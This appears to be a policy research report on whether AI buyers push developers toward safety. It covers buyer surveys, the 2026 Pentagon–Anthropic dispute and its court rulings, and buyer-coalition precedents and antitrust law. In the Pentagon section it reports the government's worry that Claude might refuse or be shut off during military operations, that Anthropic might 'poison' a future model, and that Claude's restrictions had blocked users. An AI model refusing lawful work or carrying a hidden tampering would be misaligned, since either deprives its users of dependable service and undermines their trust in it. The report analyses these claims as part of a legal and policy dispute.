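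Buyers also consider price. In VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026), 23 percent of respondents named the cost per million tokens as a factor in choosing AI infrastructure, up from 11 percent a month earlier, though a different mix of respondents may explain some of the increase. Only 10 percent had a figure for the return on their AI infrastructure that their finance department had reviewed. When so few companies check whether their own spending pays off, it would be surprising if many checked how a developer's safety practices affect other people.

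Buyers also seem to prefer real-world case studies to technical specifications. The market research firm Vanson Bourne found that 92 percent of IT and business leaders had this preference when evaluating AI. A case study can show that a product worked for another customer, such as a hospital, but it doesn't show how well the developer protects its model weights.

*My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report* (Zeltser, 2026) describes a survey of more than 300 security staff. They most often secured AI with general tools and processes they already had, followed by features from AI and cloud providers, and then products made specifically for AI security. All of these protect the customer's own systems.

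Executives are more pessimistic about switching AI vendors than companies' behavior suggests. About 70 percent of those in an IBM survey said that changing their main AI vendor or model would be difficult, according to クラウド Watch's *経営層の約7割が「主要なAIベンダーやAIモデルを切り替えることは難しい」と回答、IBM調査* (2026). Yet 47 percent of respondents to VentureBeat's October survey worked at a company that had replaced the model inside a working AI system in the previous year. Marshall (2026), in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, adds that 70 percent of the swaps took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and 36 percent took more than a month.

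Both results can be true, since about a third of all the companies in the October survey swapped models even though the work took weeks. Marshall describes companies doing this to keep up with the best model. Some of these swaps, though, may have been between models from the same developer.

None of these results comes from a question about developers' own safety practices. The closest is VentureBeat's finding that 27 percent of those who answered could not say with confidence which of their models were open-weight. These companies are very unlikely to have chosen a developer because it protects its model weights from theft.

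Interviewers would learn more by asking executives which vendor they last rejected and why than by asking whether they care about catastrophic risk, because many would say yes and then buy the cheaper model. Researchers could also offer them two similar products, one costing 5 percent more but made by a developer that lets outsiders test its models before release, and see how many choose the more expensive one.

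### Does safety win sales?

Some vendors say that openness is good for business. The owner of a one-person company that sells AI governance software told Kuehnert and colleagues that the more a vendor shares with state and local governments, "the better opportunity you'll have". But the owner also worried that public-records laws could let competitors see whatever vendors wrote. Judging by the 39 fact sheets, most vendors shared less because of this worry.

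News reports have credited Anthropic's reputation for safety with winning it business customers, but that effect is harder to assess. A reputation can affect a sale even if the buyer never reads a test result, and nobody asked the survey respondents about it. The evidence suggests that these customers are thinking about the safety of their data. PYMNTS's *The Best Enterprise AI System Is One CFOs Are Allowed to Use* (2026) argues that a vendor's data retention terms can matter more than its model's benchmark scores. A reputation for safety can therefore help vendors sell even if buyers put no pressure on them over biological weapons or stolen model weights.

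With more training and authority, buyers would probably use their leverage to improve deployment-level safety. The city with the compulsory review is a good example. But the banks and other large companies that negotiated with Anthropic over data retention already had expert staff, so lack of skill can't explain why they used their influence only to protect their own data.

The interviews suggest another explanation, that employees ask about whatever their organisation has made somebody responsible for. Cities with privacy programmes asked vendors where their training data came from and whether people had consented to its use. A city gains little from asking these questions, which partly protect strangers whose data the vendor had collected. Employees in cities without such programmes were considerably more positive about AI for policing. A buyer might start asking about a developer's safety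 practices if its rules made that part of someone's job.

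## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on use

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow "any lawful use" of the product. Anthropic would not fully agree, and the dispute that followed is the best-documented case of a large buyer pressing a frontier developer. The fullest account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a 59-page ruling by Judge Rita Lin. Much of its evidence came from Anthropic's executives, but the government did not challenge most of that evidence.

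### From contract to ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year contract worth up to $200 million. OpenAI, Google and xAI got contracts with the same ceiling that summer.

Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these terms and could not see how the military used its model.

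In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon got much of what it wanted through negotiation, before anyone made a threat.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and said that other vendors had never raised such concerns. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the military and its partners. Or he might get Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires.

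Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The next day Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Amodei, emailed him about their draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

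### The suppliers who accepted

The Pentagon had other developers to turn to. xAI had reportedly already accepted "all lawful use" for classified work, and OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the ban.

OpenAI's published terms let the military use its models for all lawful purposes. OpenAI said the deal respected its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, but the limit on weapons applied only where law or Pentagon policy already required human control. OpenAI also kept its safety filters in place. Within days, after criticism, it added a sentence saying the military would not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff.

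Google reportedly signed a similar deal in April. The deal stated that the military should not use Google's models for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gave the company no veto over lawful operations.

This looks like leakage, with the disputed uses moving to suppliers whose terms allow more of them. Anthropic's refusal may have changed who supplies the military more than what the military does. But the refusal seems to have somewhat affected its competitors' contracts, since OpenAI probably would not have added its sentence on surveillance if Anthropic had quietly accepted the Pentagon's terms.

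### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, which send challenges to different courts.

| | Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, add malicious functions or otherwise subvert it | The same kinds of acts, or "manipulate" the product |
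| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September 2026) |

Lin ruled that Section 3252 concerns covert acts, such as hiding malicious code, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. The Pentagon based its whole case on a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced the ban. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. But Anthropic cannot access a model once it is running on Pentagon systems, and in court the government dropped that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. Lin replied that the Pentagon tests each new model and decides when to start using it.

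She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, which the First Amendment protects, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She did not think officials really feared sabotage. Days before the designation, Hegseth had suggested Claude was essential enough to commandeer, and afterwards the government discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos. Her ruling also struck down Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, which the government's lawyers conceded had no basis in law.

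The D.C. Circuit had a broader law to apply. The news site Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion, which Judge Gregory Katsas wrote and Judge Neomi Rao joined. The judges held that a company can "manipulate" a product with good intentions, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version. The lack of a remote off switch did not settle the matter, because the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber." The court also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026).

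The majority accepted that Hegseth could break with Anthropic completely instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude. It also excused the lack of advance notice because Anthropic had since seen the Pentagon's reasons, answered them and lost.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" should mean something deliberately subversive and deceptive, because it appears in the law beside words such as "sabotage." In her view, the law was not meant to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits that the government dislikes. She also warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

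The courts split partly because the laws they applied are worded differently, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. But they also disagreed about why the government acted. Lin thought the main reason was Anthropic's criticism, while the D.C. Circuit majority thought it was Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term. The events fit both explanations, since Anthropic refused the term and publicly explained its refusal at almost the same time.

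Lin's explanation seems stronger for the government-wide ban, because stopping civilian agencies from using Claude does not make military operations more dependable. The government also told her court that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of its contract. She took this as an admission that accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have saved the company. The majority's explanation is more plausible for the narrower decision to remove Claude from Pentagon systems.

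Neither ruling is necessarily final. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted on 20 November that the court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported in August that the government was expected to appeal Lin's ruling.

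### Who should decide how the military uses a model?

The Pentagon's best argument is that it needs a model it can depend on. A commander might rely on Claude to sort incoming drones by threat during an attack, with only seconds to respond. If the model refused because a person had not approved each shot, people could die. Katsas called the prospect of constrained models shutting down during operations "deeply sobering," according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Michael said that Anthropic had offered exceptions to its limits, but that the Pentagon would have had to call the company in real time to get one.

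He also cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use. A military planner could still reasonably worry that Anthropic might object to the next operation.

The Pentagon can also argue that voters choose the president and that Congress and the courts decide what is lawful, while nobody elected Anthropic's executives. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects to a vendor supplying a critical system while keeping control over its lawful uses.

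Anthropic's best argument is that it knows how its product fails. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. An aircraft maker can likewise refuse to certify a plane for a manoeuvre it has not tested without claiming authority over the air force.

On surveillance, Anthropic argued that the law has not caught up with AI. An agency might lawfully hold millions of records that it could never afford to pay people to read. A model can read them all, so the law now permits much more than legislators probably intended. Anthropic had kept both limits throughout its work with the Pentagon, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier.

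Both arguments are good and mostly compatible. A military that needs unrestricted use should buy from a developer that offers it, and developers should be free not to sell for uses they think are unsafe. The Pentagon's argument justifies replacing Claude in its own systems, but not telling an aircraft-parts supplier to stop using Claude for payroll.

### How much of the pressure came from spending?

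The contract was worth at most $200 million over two years. Half a year's share of that maximum, $50 million, was about 0.3 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. In the earlier bargaining model, with a margin of 0.6, the certain loss of $100 million a year in sales reduces annual profit by $60 million. Anthropic was evidently willing to lose that much to keep its two limits.

The government's other measures threatened far more of Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic told Lin's court that the measures, if they stood, would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related customers by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars." If the total loss were $2 billion, roughly the lowest figure that phrase allows, the contract would account for a twentieth of it. Anthropic made this forecast while asking the court for help, so it may be too high.

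Hegseth's announcement would have done even more damage to Anthropic if companies had taken it literally. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the Pentagon, so they would have had to choose between the military and Anthropic. Amazon's and Google's clouds handled about $7.8 billion of Anthropic's sales in the first half of 2026, more than 150 times the maximum value of its Pentagon contract for the same period. Both companies also rent Anthropic computers that it could not quickly replace. The Pentagon could therefore have put more of Anthropic's business at risk than an ordinary customer, which can withdraw only its own spending.

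Lin made a similar distinction between the government's contractual power, such as ending or declining to award a contract, and its sovereign power. She put the ban in the sovereign category because the government had excluded Anthropic from all federal work and told private companies to boycott it. The distinction is less clear in economic terms. Anthropic would also have lost more than the Pentagon contract if every agency had chosen another vendor, and its forecast does not separate that loss from the effect on private contractors.

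On these figures, nearly all the pressure after 27 February came from state power. That pressure failed to win the last two concessions, whereas the earlier negotiations had won most of what the Pentagon wanted. Anthropic may have made those earlier concessions partly to support national security, and not only for the contract's money.

### What happened to Anthropic's other customers

More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns about the government's actions. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to weapons. Trade associations told the court that their members' contracts had ended and that companies did not know what to do about products containing work done with Claude.

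Some of this caution went beyond what the designations required. In the San Francisco case, the government's lawyers retreated from Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity, and Lin blocked it on 26 March. The D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the other designation, but that designation barred Claude only from Pentagon work on covered systems, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit*. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome still suggested in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* that contractors consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely. A company with one military contract may find dropping them easier than proving which employees used Claude and for what work.

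The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that the government's lawyers also said the Section 3252 designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system. That position is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage, since a hostile model could hide a flaw in the code.

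Reuters reported Anthropic's claim that the designation had already cost it billions. Its published sales don't show such a loss, since revenue kept growing quickly in the second and third quarters. Lin gave little weight to growth after her March order, because by then she had blocked the measures before her. However, the other designation, a narrow ban on Pentagon use, stayed in force throughout. It seems to have done little visible harm to sales, though they might have grown faster without it. When the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend that ban, it described the danger to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm," according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

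Other parts of the government quickly went back to Anthropic. In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use Mythos, and by October GSA was offering agencies Claude at a discount.

### Pressure to remove a safeguard

The Pentagon used its purchasing power to remove limits that Anthropic had set to protect people outside the contract, whereas advocates of public purchasing power tend to assume that a government will use it to make developers more careful. GSA's first draft clause would have extended much the same demand to civilian agencies. The banks that negotiated with Anthropic over data retention also wanted to reduce a safety measure, though for very different reasons.

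The dispute shows that a buyer can be large, determined and well staffed and still push a developer towards fewer safeguards, though one dispute with one administration cannot show what governments usually do with this power. A defence secretary with other aims could use the same methods to demand more safeguards. Other developers now know that openly refusing a military use can lead to a public ban and months in court, so they may set fewer limits.

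## Organising buyers: coalitions, their precedents and their legal limits

The buyers most likely to want more safeguards from AI developers are much smaller than the Pentagon, so they would have to act together. The closest precedent for activists organising such buyers is a 2009 student campaign that got more than 100 American universities to drop the clothing company Russell Athletic. The company then replaced a factory it had closed in Honduras with a unionised one.

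### How students won the Russell Athletic campaign

American universities license clothing companies to put their names and logos on sweatshirts. A university can withdraw a licence much as a buyer can cancel an order, although in this case the company pays the university. Student activists founded United Students Against Sweatshops in 1997 to use this leverage. Universities adopted labour codes for their licensees, but the students thought the codes were ineffective without independent checks, so in 2000 they set up the Worker Rights Consortium (WRC), which investigates factories for the universities.

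Pozen (2011), then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, described the WRC's structure in a letter. Each university paid 1 percent of its licensing income, with a minimum of $1,500 and a maximum of $50,000. The board had five representatives of the student group, five of the universities and five labour experts, with no seats for clothing companies.

For years this achieved little that lasted. Kumar and Mahoney (2014), in *Stitching Together*, describe a Dominican factory whose workers won a union contract with the campaigners' help, after which the brands moved their orders elsewhere until the factory closed. (Both men worked on the Russell campaign, so they are well informed about it but not neutral.)

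The Russell dispute began much the same way. Workers at Jerzees de Honduras, a factory owned by Russell's parent company, Fruit of the Loom, started organising a union in 2007. In October 2008, days after pay talks broke down, the company announced that it would close the factory, citing economic reasons. The factory closed in January 2009, and 1,200 people lost their jobs. The WRC investigated and concluded that the company had closed it because it wanted to get rid of the union, which broke the labour codes in its university licences.

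The Fair Labor Association, which clothing brands helped to fund and govern, at first found too little evidence against the company. Its investigator had interviewed workers in groups inside the factory, at times with a plant manager outside the door (Anner 2022, *Bargaining for Decent Work and Beyond*). The association reversed its finding after an outside expert criticised these methods. If universities had relied on the association alone, the campaign might have ended with the first finding.

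Students could now ask each university to enforce a term that its licence already contained. The day after the factory closed, two union leaders began a tour of American campuses. According to Columbia Magazine's *Universities' Boycott Wins Garment Workers Right to Unionize*, more than 80 universities had dropped Russell by that summer. Anner puts the final number at about 110. Kumar and Mahoney count up to 132, including universities that had no contract to cancel but promised not to sign one. They value the boycott at more than $50 million. Some shops also stopped selling the company's clothes.

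In November 2009 Fruit of the Loom signed an agreement with the union. The company promised to open a new factory, rehire the workers and stay neutral if workers organised at its other Honduran factories. Either side could take an unresolved dispute to binding arbitration.

The universities gave up very little, because another company could make the same sweatshirt. Each also had the kind of separate incentive to act that, in Olson's theory of collective action, large groups usually lack. An administrator who did nothing could expect protests from students on that campus, whatever other universities did.

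The demand was easy to check, since anyone could see whether the factory had reopened. Russell also couldn't blame a contractor, because its parent company owned the factory. The parent company had invested too much in Honduran textile mills to leave the country easily. Ownership helped but may not have been essential. In 2010, after several universities cancelled its contracts, Nike agreed to pay workers who were owed $2.2 million at two Honduran contractors.

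The effects seem to have lasted. By the end of 2021, union agreements covered 44 percent of Honduras's garment workers. In Anner's survey of 387 workers in export factories, those with an agreement earned 7 percent more than those whose factories had only corporate inspections. Unions may have found it easier to organise the better factories, and trade unionists helped run the survey, so the agreements may not account for the whole difference.

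A more ambitious plan by the same campaigners went badly. In 2005 they proposed that companies make at least 75 percent of university clothing in factories that had a democratic union and paid a living wage. By 2007 only five factories were even potential candidates. Opponents said the plan broke antitrust law, and the Justice Department did not clear it until December 2011.

### Hospitals and safer furniture

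Hospitals already have organisations that could make a shared demand on their behalf. According to a trade association figure reported in Knowledge at Wharton, hospitals buy 72 percent of their supplies through group purchasing organisations, which negotiate for many hospitals at once.

Health Care Without Harm, an environmental campaign group, worked with a partner organisation to write a single list of chemicals that hospital furniture should not contain, including flame retardants, formaldehyde and PVC. Health Care Without Harm's *GPOs Show Significant Progress in Sourcing Healthier Furnishings* reports that 33 manufacturers, including all the largest makers of institutional furniture, put forward products that qualified. HealthTrust, which buys for 1,400 hospitals, then announced that all its furniture suppliers had at least one product that met the standard.

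This is the campaigners' own account, and it relies more on counts of products offered than of products sold. Price is still often the most important factor in hospital purchasing. Premier, another large purchasing group, wrote that it had shifted some markets to safer alternatives but that protecting the public also required a change in policy. The case was also easier than AI because safer furniture protects a hospital's own patients and staff, and a manufacturer can sell a safer chair to one customer without changing the rest of its range.

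Still, the campaigners reached hospitals efficiently by writing the specification once and putting it where hospitals already bought supplies, so a hospital didn't need a chemist or a negotiator. A purchasing group could similarly include a question about the underlying model's testing in every AI contract it offers. A company selling note-taking software would then have to get an answer from the model's developer or explain why it couldn't.

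### Public agencies that share contracts

The GovAI Coalition is the closest equivalent to a purchasing group for public-sector AI. San José started it in 2023 after vendors were reluctant to answer questions about privacy and data, according to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*. About 50 agencies came to the first meeting. *San Jose moves GovAI coalition into non-profit model* (Andrews, 2026) reports that the coalition had members from more than 900 agencies by April 2026.

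The coalition has grown impressively, but so far it has produced mostly paperwork. Agencies don't have to use its fact sheet or contract terms, and vendors face no penalty for leaving the sheet half empty, as many have.

Joint buying could change this, because if hundreds of agencies bought through one agreement, a vendor that refused to answer could lose all of them. The GovAI Coalition has worked with a company called Pavilion to open a hub for AI contracts, and one of its committees set a 12-month goal of up to three cooperative purchasing agreements. San José's council has voted to turn the coalition into an independent non-profit, which will be able to accept philanthropic money. A donor worried about catastrophic risk could then pay for staff to draft and check a question about developer-level safety, if the member agencies agreed to include it.

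### The campaign against Grok

Public Citizen, a consumer-rights group, has led an attempt to stop the US government using Grok, xAI's chatbot. Axios (2025) reported that more than 30 organisations wrote to the White House budget office in August 2025. They argued that Grok lacked safety testing and that its biased answers violated President Trump's order against "woke AI". Most of these groups opposed many of Trump's policies, so they sensibly chose an argument that his officials had already accepted.

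The first letter did not work. Within two months, the GSA had agreed to offer Grok to every federal agency until March 2027. The price was $0.42 per agency, according to a second letter from Public Citizen (2025). The groups wrote a third time in early 2026, after Grok had produced sexualised images of women and apparent minors without their consent. According to Decrypt's *Group Asks Federal Agency to Halt Use of Elon Musk's Grok AI*, Public Citizen said the budget office had not replied to either earlier letter. Six Democratic senators also questioned the Pentagon's plans for Grok that February.

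xAI did agree to government testing of its models in May 2026, but there is no evidence that the letters influenced this.

The groups had a much weaker position than the students because they did not buy Grok and the budget office lost nothing by ignoring them. They also asked for a complete ban, which left officials no easy concession. A request to pause new uses until an outside body had tested Grok might have been harder to refuse, although an administration that disliked the groups could have ignored it too.

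No AI safety group has run a well-known campaign aimed at corporate buyers, and nobody has yet visibly tried with banks or hospitals what the students did with universities, though smaller or private efforts may exist. The letter to Trump from Americans for Responsible Innovation came close, but it concerned federal contracts.

### What antitrust law allows

American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, including, in some cases, agreements not to do business with someone. Two Supreme Court cases show where the line falls between lawful and unlawful joint refusals.

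In 1983, private lawyers who defended poor people in Washington, D.C., agreed to take no new cases until the city paid them more. The Supreme Court ruled in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) that this was illegal price-fixing, even if higher pay might have led to better legal defence. The Court had earlier considered a boycott with a different aim in *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982). Black residents of a Mississippi county had boycotted white merchants to demand racial equality, rather than higher pay for their own work. The Court held that the First Amendment protected the peaceful parts of the boycott, so the merchants could not recover damages for business lost because of those parts.

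Hospitals asking for independent tests of AI models would not be trying to raise their income, so their case would be closer to that of the Mississippi residents. But they are businesses making joint commercial decisions, and a court might not give them the same protection as citizens protesting against discrimination. If they also used the coalition to negotiate a discount, they would find it harder to claim that its purpose was political.

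The Justice Department's 2011 letter on the students' clothing plan is probably the most useful guide. Pozen wrote that the department did not intend to challenge the plan, reasoning that each university could decide whether to use the terms and that the factories involved were a tiny part of the labour market. She added that the plan might even increase competition by letting companies compete on working conditions that shoppers could trust. Such a letter covers only the department's own intentions, so a company that loses business can still sue.

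Suppliers take a buyers' coalition most seriously when it is large and its members have bound themselves to act, but both features increase its legal risk. The Brazilian soy traders formed a coalition of this kind and faced a cartel investigation. A coalition of AI buyers could be smaller and still succeed, because when a developer tests a model before release, all its customers benefit.

### Sued out of existence

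A lawsuit can force a coalition to close even if the coalition would have won in court. The Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) was an advertisers' initiative to keep advertisements away from harmful content. Elon Musk's company X sued it in August 2024, claiming that it had organised an illegal boycott that cost X billions of dollars. Two days later, GARM said it would close because it couldn't afford to fight the case (Webster, 2024).

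A federal judge in Texas dismissed the suit in March 2026, according to Reuters' *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Musk's X Corp accusing advertisers of illegal boycott* (2026). GARM had closed 19 months earlier. The judge found that X had not shown the kind of harm that antitrust law covers. The law firm Simpson Thacher (2026), which represented one of the advertisers, quotes her as saying that X's only complaint was that "its customers collectively chose X's competitors over X." That reasoning would help AI buyers, though another court might not follow it.

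xAI, the maker of Grok, is another of Musk's companies, so an AI coalition should expect a similar lawsuit. It would need money for lawyers before it announced anything.

### Limits on states and cities

State and local governments face an additional problem, because courts sometimes treat their purchasing rules as regulation. Wisconsin refused to buy from companies that had repeatedly broken federal labour law. The Supreme Court struck this policy down in *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), because the state was using its spending to punish conduct that Congress had assigned a federal agency to police. But in the *Boston Harbor* case (1993), the Court let a Massachusetts agency require contractors on a harbour clean-up to follow a labour agreement, because the agency was trying to get its own project finished, as a private owner might.

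In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the US Supreme Court rejected a Massachusetts law that penalised bidders for doing business in Burma, because the law interfered with sanctions that Congress had given the president power to adjust.

A city that requires testing of the model it is buying resembles the harbour agency, while one that refuses all of a developer's products because of a model kept for the developer's own staff is more like Wisconsin. This is a problem for cities that want to promote developer-level safety, which largely concerns conduct outside any one purchase. *Gould* and *Crosby* both depended on federal laws that already covered the subject, so a broad federal AI law could make such purchasing rules much riskier. Private universities and hospitals do not face this risk, so they could ask for more.

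### Who might join, and what they could ask for

The best candidates for a buyers' coalition have a public mission, somebody who can embarrass them, and a realistic alternative to any one developer. Few buyers have all three and also spend a lot.

| Buyers | Who could put pressure on them | How easily they could leave a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | Students, teaching staff | Fairly easily for general chatbots, less so for specialised research |
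| Non-profit hospital groups | Doctors, patients, donors | With difficulty if the model comes inside Epic's software |
| Cities and states | Voters, elected councils | Fairly easily for separate tools, with difficulty for office software |
| Charitable foundations | Staff, the groups they fund | Easily, but they spend little |
| Banks | Regulators, shareholders | Often easily, and they spend a lot |

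Universities look like the best place to start a coalition. Many have both AI researchers who can judge a developer's answers and students who can organise. Banks would bring far more money, and their security chiefs have already negotiated with Anthropic as a group, but the chiefs did so to protect their banks' own data. Banks would be more likely to join once others had drafted the terms.

The coalition would do best to make one demand that a purchasing manager could check in five minutes. A good candidate is that **an outside evaluator must finish testing each new frontier model for dangerous abilities before its release**. The evaluator would publish a page giving the dates, the access it received and anything the developer refused to show it. Buyers would not need to understand the tests or see dangerous details.

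The last item on that page matters most, because an outside reviewer depends on what the company agrees to hand over, as METR's and FedRAMP's reviews showed. Refusing would hurt a developer much more if its customers learned of it. The evaluator should probably not be a government body alone, since officials can tell such a body to stop publishing, as they reportedly did in June 2026.

The WRC is a workable model for the coalition's organisation. Developers would have no seats on the board, which would protect its independence and make it harder to accuse one developer of using the coalition against another. If 100 universities each spent $1 million a year on AI and paid 1 percent of that to the coalition, its budget would be $1 million a year. This could pay for a small staff to read the evaluators' statements, but not for the tests or a long lawsuit.

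Each member would decide for itself whether to put the condition in its contracts. It would first raise problems with the developer privately, as Columbia usually did with clothing companies, and then stop new spending if the statement did not appear.

The bargaining model gives a rough estimate of how large a coalition needs to be. Suppose the outside tests cost a developer $20 million a year, including the cost of delay, and its margin is 0.6. If each university spends $1 million a year with that developer and has a 90 percent chance of leaving, 38 universities are enough. If the chance is only 20 percent, 167 are needed. These inputs are invented, but the students recruited about 110 universities, which is within that range.

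A boycott the size of the Russell boycott, about $50 million, would also be small relative to a large AI developer's revenue. Anthropic took in that much about every seven hours in the third quarter of 2026. Universities could plausibly win a cheap measure from a developer that size, but not an expensive one.

### Objections

Organisers might settle for something symbolic. A university president would readily sign a pledge to buy "responsible AI", and developers could respond by pointing to certificates they already hold. Even requiring outside testing might change little at first, because the leading developers have already agreed to some government testing. The requirement would mainly discourage them from stopping the tests, rushing the evaluator or withholding information, which is a modest gain. Organisers could also demand too much, as the students did when they asked for factories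 that barely existed. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* similarly warns public buyers that unrealistic demands can prolong negotiations or cause them to fail.

A harder problem is that buyers want the best model. Sweatshirts are largely interchangeable, but a university that gives up the leading model may put its own researchers at a disadvantage. Members could keep their existing accounts and withhold only new spending, which would make the promise easier to keep but also weaken it. If each university in the example put only a tenth of its spending at risk, the coalition would need 371 members instead of 38. The coalition would have the best chance of success when two or three developers have models of similar quality, and it should probably wait until then to ask members to act on their promise.

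Pressure could also end up favouring less careful developers. Campaigners can criticise only what they know about, and Anthropic has published far more about its models' failures than it had to. If the coalition punished Anthropic for those disclosures, other developers would learn to say less. Members should therefore treat a missing statement as worse than an unflattering one, and hold every developer to the same condition, including those that publish their models' weights.

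Customers outside the coalition could still choose whichever model came out first. If the tests took two weeks, a developer that skipped them would gain at most a two-week lead, which few customers would notice. If they took six months, it would have time to take a large part of the market. The coalition would do better to begin with short tests and ask for longer ones only after the main competitors had accepted them.
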